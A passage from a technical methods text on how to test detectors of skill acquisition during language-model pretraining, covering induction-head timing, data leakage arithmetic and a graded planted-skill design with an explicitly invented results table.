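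A high correlation over such a wide range can hide large errors in individual dates. Pythia-14M trains on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, so the formula gives about step 390. When Chen, Luo and Pan tracked the heads in that model, most of the rise came between steps 1,200 and 2,000. The formula predicts the start of the rise, which may explain some of the gap. A team would still have to measure the date in its own runs.

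The gaps between checkpoints add more uncertainty. Aoyama and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 10 million tokens between 10 and 100 million tokens, which is about every 610 steps in the example above. They could not use the published OLMo models because the earliest checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens, by which point induction heads have probably formed.

The formula contains no information about the text itself. The text seems mainly to determine whether the heads form and how sharply. In experiments with generated text, Aoyama and colleagues varied two quantities. Frequency, P_A, is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the same sequence. Reliability, P_B, is the probability that such a token has the same successor as before. Heads formed only if reliability was above roughly

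P_B = 0.156 · P_A^−0.378.

The tokens that follow repeats must match about 37 per cent of the time if 10 per cent of tokens are repeats, and 89 per cent of the time if only 1 per cent are.

Aoyama and colleagues also varied the proportion of natural text sequences that contained a repeated pair of tokens. More repetition made the rise steeper without significantly changing when it happened. This could give researchers a natural transition whose sharpness they can adjust. But the correlation between repetition and the timing of the rise was −0.64, and only seven of these runs formed induction heads, which is too few to rule out a real shift in timing.

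A natural transition, such as the formation of induction heads, has all the complications that a detector will face in practice. But repeated pairs are in the training data from the first step, so this transition has no exposure onset and no twin. It also involves only one ability.

For other abilities, researchers can at least look up when the relevant text appeared. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) did this for five kinds of English grammar in models with 35 to 130 million parameters. It divided test sentences by whether their key phrases had appeared word for word in the text the model had seen. If a model does well on the familiar phrases first and on the others only later, the delay indicates when it moved from remembered phrases to a more general rule. The division is imperfect because the model may have seen a close variant of a phrase it never saw word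 for word.

### How leaked data shifts the date

As the designs become more natural, the exposure onset says less and less about the acquisition time.

| Design | What the exposure onset fixes | Other sources of the skill | Comparison without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | the first planted sum | almost none | twin run |
| Invented facts | the first paraphrase | none | twin run |
| Skills that need real knowledge | the exercises, not the knowledge | ordinary text supplies half of what is needed | twin run |
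| Random natural items | the additional copies | copies already on the web | omitted items |
| Delayed real data | the main supply | related text throughout training | run that never gets the data |
| Natural transitions | nothing | all of the training data | none |

Simple arithmetic shows how much other sources can matter. Suppose a model gains a skill after seeing a fixed amount of relevant text, equal to 5 full steps' worth of tokens. The team plants the skill at a dose of 0.1 per cent from step 10,000. If web text contains nothing relevant, the model gains the skill 5,000 steps later, at step 15,000. Now let a share ε of all web text be relevant. If the model gains the skill after the onset, it does so at step t, where

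ε · t + 0.001 · (t − 10,000) = 5.

| Relevant share of web text | Skill appears with planting | Skill appears without planting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | never |
| 0.01% | 13,600 | 50,000 |
| 0.03% | 11,500 | 16,700 |
| 0.05% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.3% | 1,700 | 1,700 |

With a leak of 0.03 per cent, the twin run gains the skill only about 5,000 steps after the planted run, so it is no longer a clean negative control. At 0.05 per cent, the model gains the skill just as the planted data begins, and at 0.3 per cent it has the skill long before then. The calculation exaggerates the effect of small leaks because it assumes that all relevant text is equally useful and that any dose works eventually, whereas Chan and colleagues' models never learned to compare countries at a dose of 0.01 per cent. Even so, a team that uses natural material should test for the skill just before the planted data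 begins and keep testing the twin run afterwards.

### A graded test

Every design involves a tradeoff, so a single design cannot show how a detector's performance changes as planted skills become more natural. A team can measure this by planting the same skill in several versions, each harder to separate from ordinary text than the last. The modular sums can be planted in four such versions.

The first version uses invented symbols in a fixed template. The second keeps the template but uses common nouns. The third uses the same nouns with uneven frequencies and puts the sums into many differently worded sentences. The fourth uses similarly varied sentences but replaces the nouns with names of elements. All four versions have the same arithmetic, dose and exposure onset. The team should measure the separability of each version, for example by surprisal and gradient overlap, because the expected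 order of separability may be wrong. A sentence that adds carbon to oxygen might have higher surprisal than one that adds rivers to tables.

Each of the four versions gets ten runs with different seeds. All four can share the same ten twins without sums, which makes 50 runs in total. In each planted run, the team measures when the model acquires the skill, and excludes the run if it never does. An alarm counts as a hit if it comes within 1,000 steps of when the model acquires the skill.

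The team also has to hold the false-alarm rate constant, or a detector could score well by raising more alarms. It can use separate runs without sums to choose a threshold that gives an average of one alarm per 20,000 steps. Some of these alarms will reflect natural transitions, which are unrelated to the sums. At this rate, about 10 per cent of the 2,000-step scoring windows will contain an alarm by chance, and the team can check this figure against the twins. The results below are invented, and the row for the twins uses the same windows as the element sums.

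| Version | Hits | 95% interval for the true rate | Median timing error of hits (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented symbols, one template | 10 of 10 | 69–100% | 100 |
| Common nouns, one template | 9 of 10 | 55–100% | 200 |
| Common nouns, uneven frequencies, varied sentences | 6 of 10 | 26–88% | 450 |
| Element names, varied sentences | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | 600 |
| Twins without sums | 1 of 10 | 0–45% | none |

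Ten runs per version are too few to show that the decline is as steady as it looks. The detector almost certainly does worse on the element sums than on the first version, since a gap as large as 10 against 3 would arise only about 0.3 per cent of the time if it were equally good at both. But a gap as large as 9 against 6 would arise by chance about 30 per cent of the time. The detector may not respond to the element sums at all, since a gap as large as 3 against 1 would arise by chance more than half the time.

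The timing errors in the last column make the detector look better than it is, because any alarm more than 1,000 steps from the right date counts as a miss and is left out. Harder versions probably have more of these large errors excluded. The team should therefore repeat the analysis with a wider window, even though it will include more chance alarms.

To estimate a detection rate of around 60 per cent to within 10 points, a team would need about 92 runs for each version. It could save computing time by planting several unrelated skills in the same run, as Bordt and Pawelczyk did with their ten experiments, but the results within a run would not be fully independent because they share a seed and a training history. With m skills per run and a correlation r between their results, dividing the total number of skills by 1 + (m − 1)r gives the equivalent number of independent tests. Five skills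 in each of ten runs, with a correlation of 0.2, would be equivalent to about 28 independent tests instead of 50.

The same runs also contain natural transitions, which the team can place on the same scale. Suppose induction heads fall between the second and third versions in both the size of the loss drop and the width of the transition. The detector should then find them in roughly 60 to 90 per cent of runs, which the team can check. If it finds them much less often, the team's measure of separability omits something that affects detection. A natural transition that is fainter or more gradual than the element sums is outside the tested range, so the team would need a harder version to estimate how often the detector would find it.
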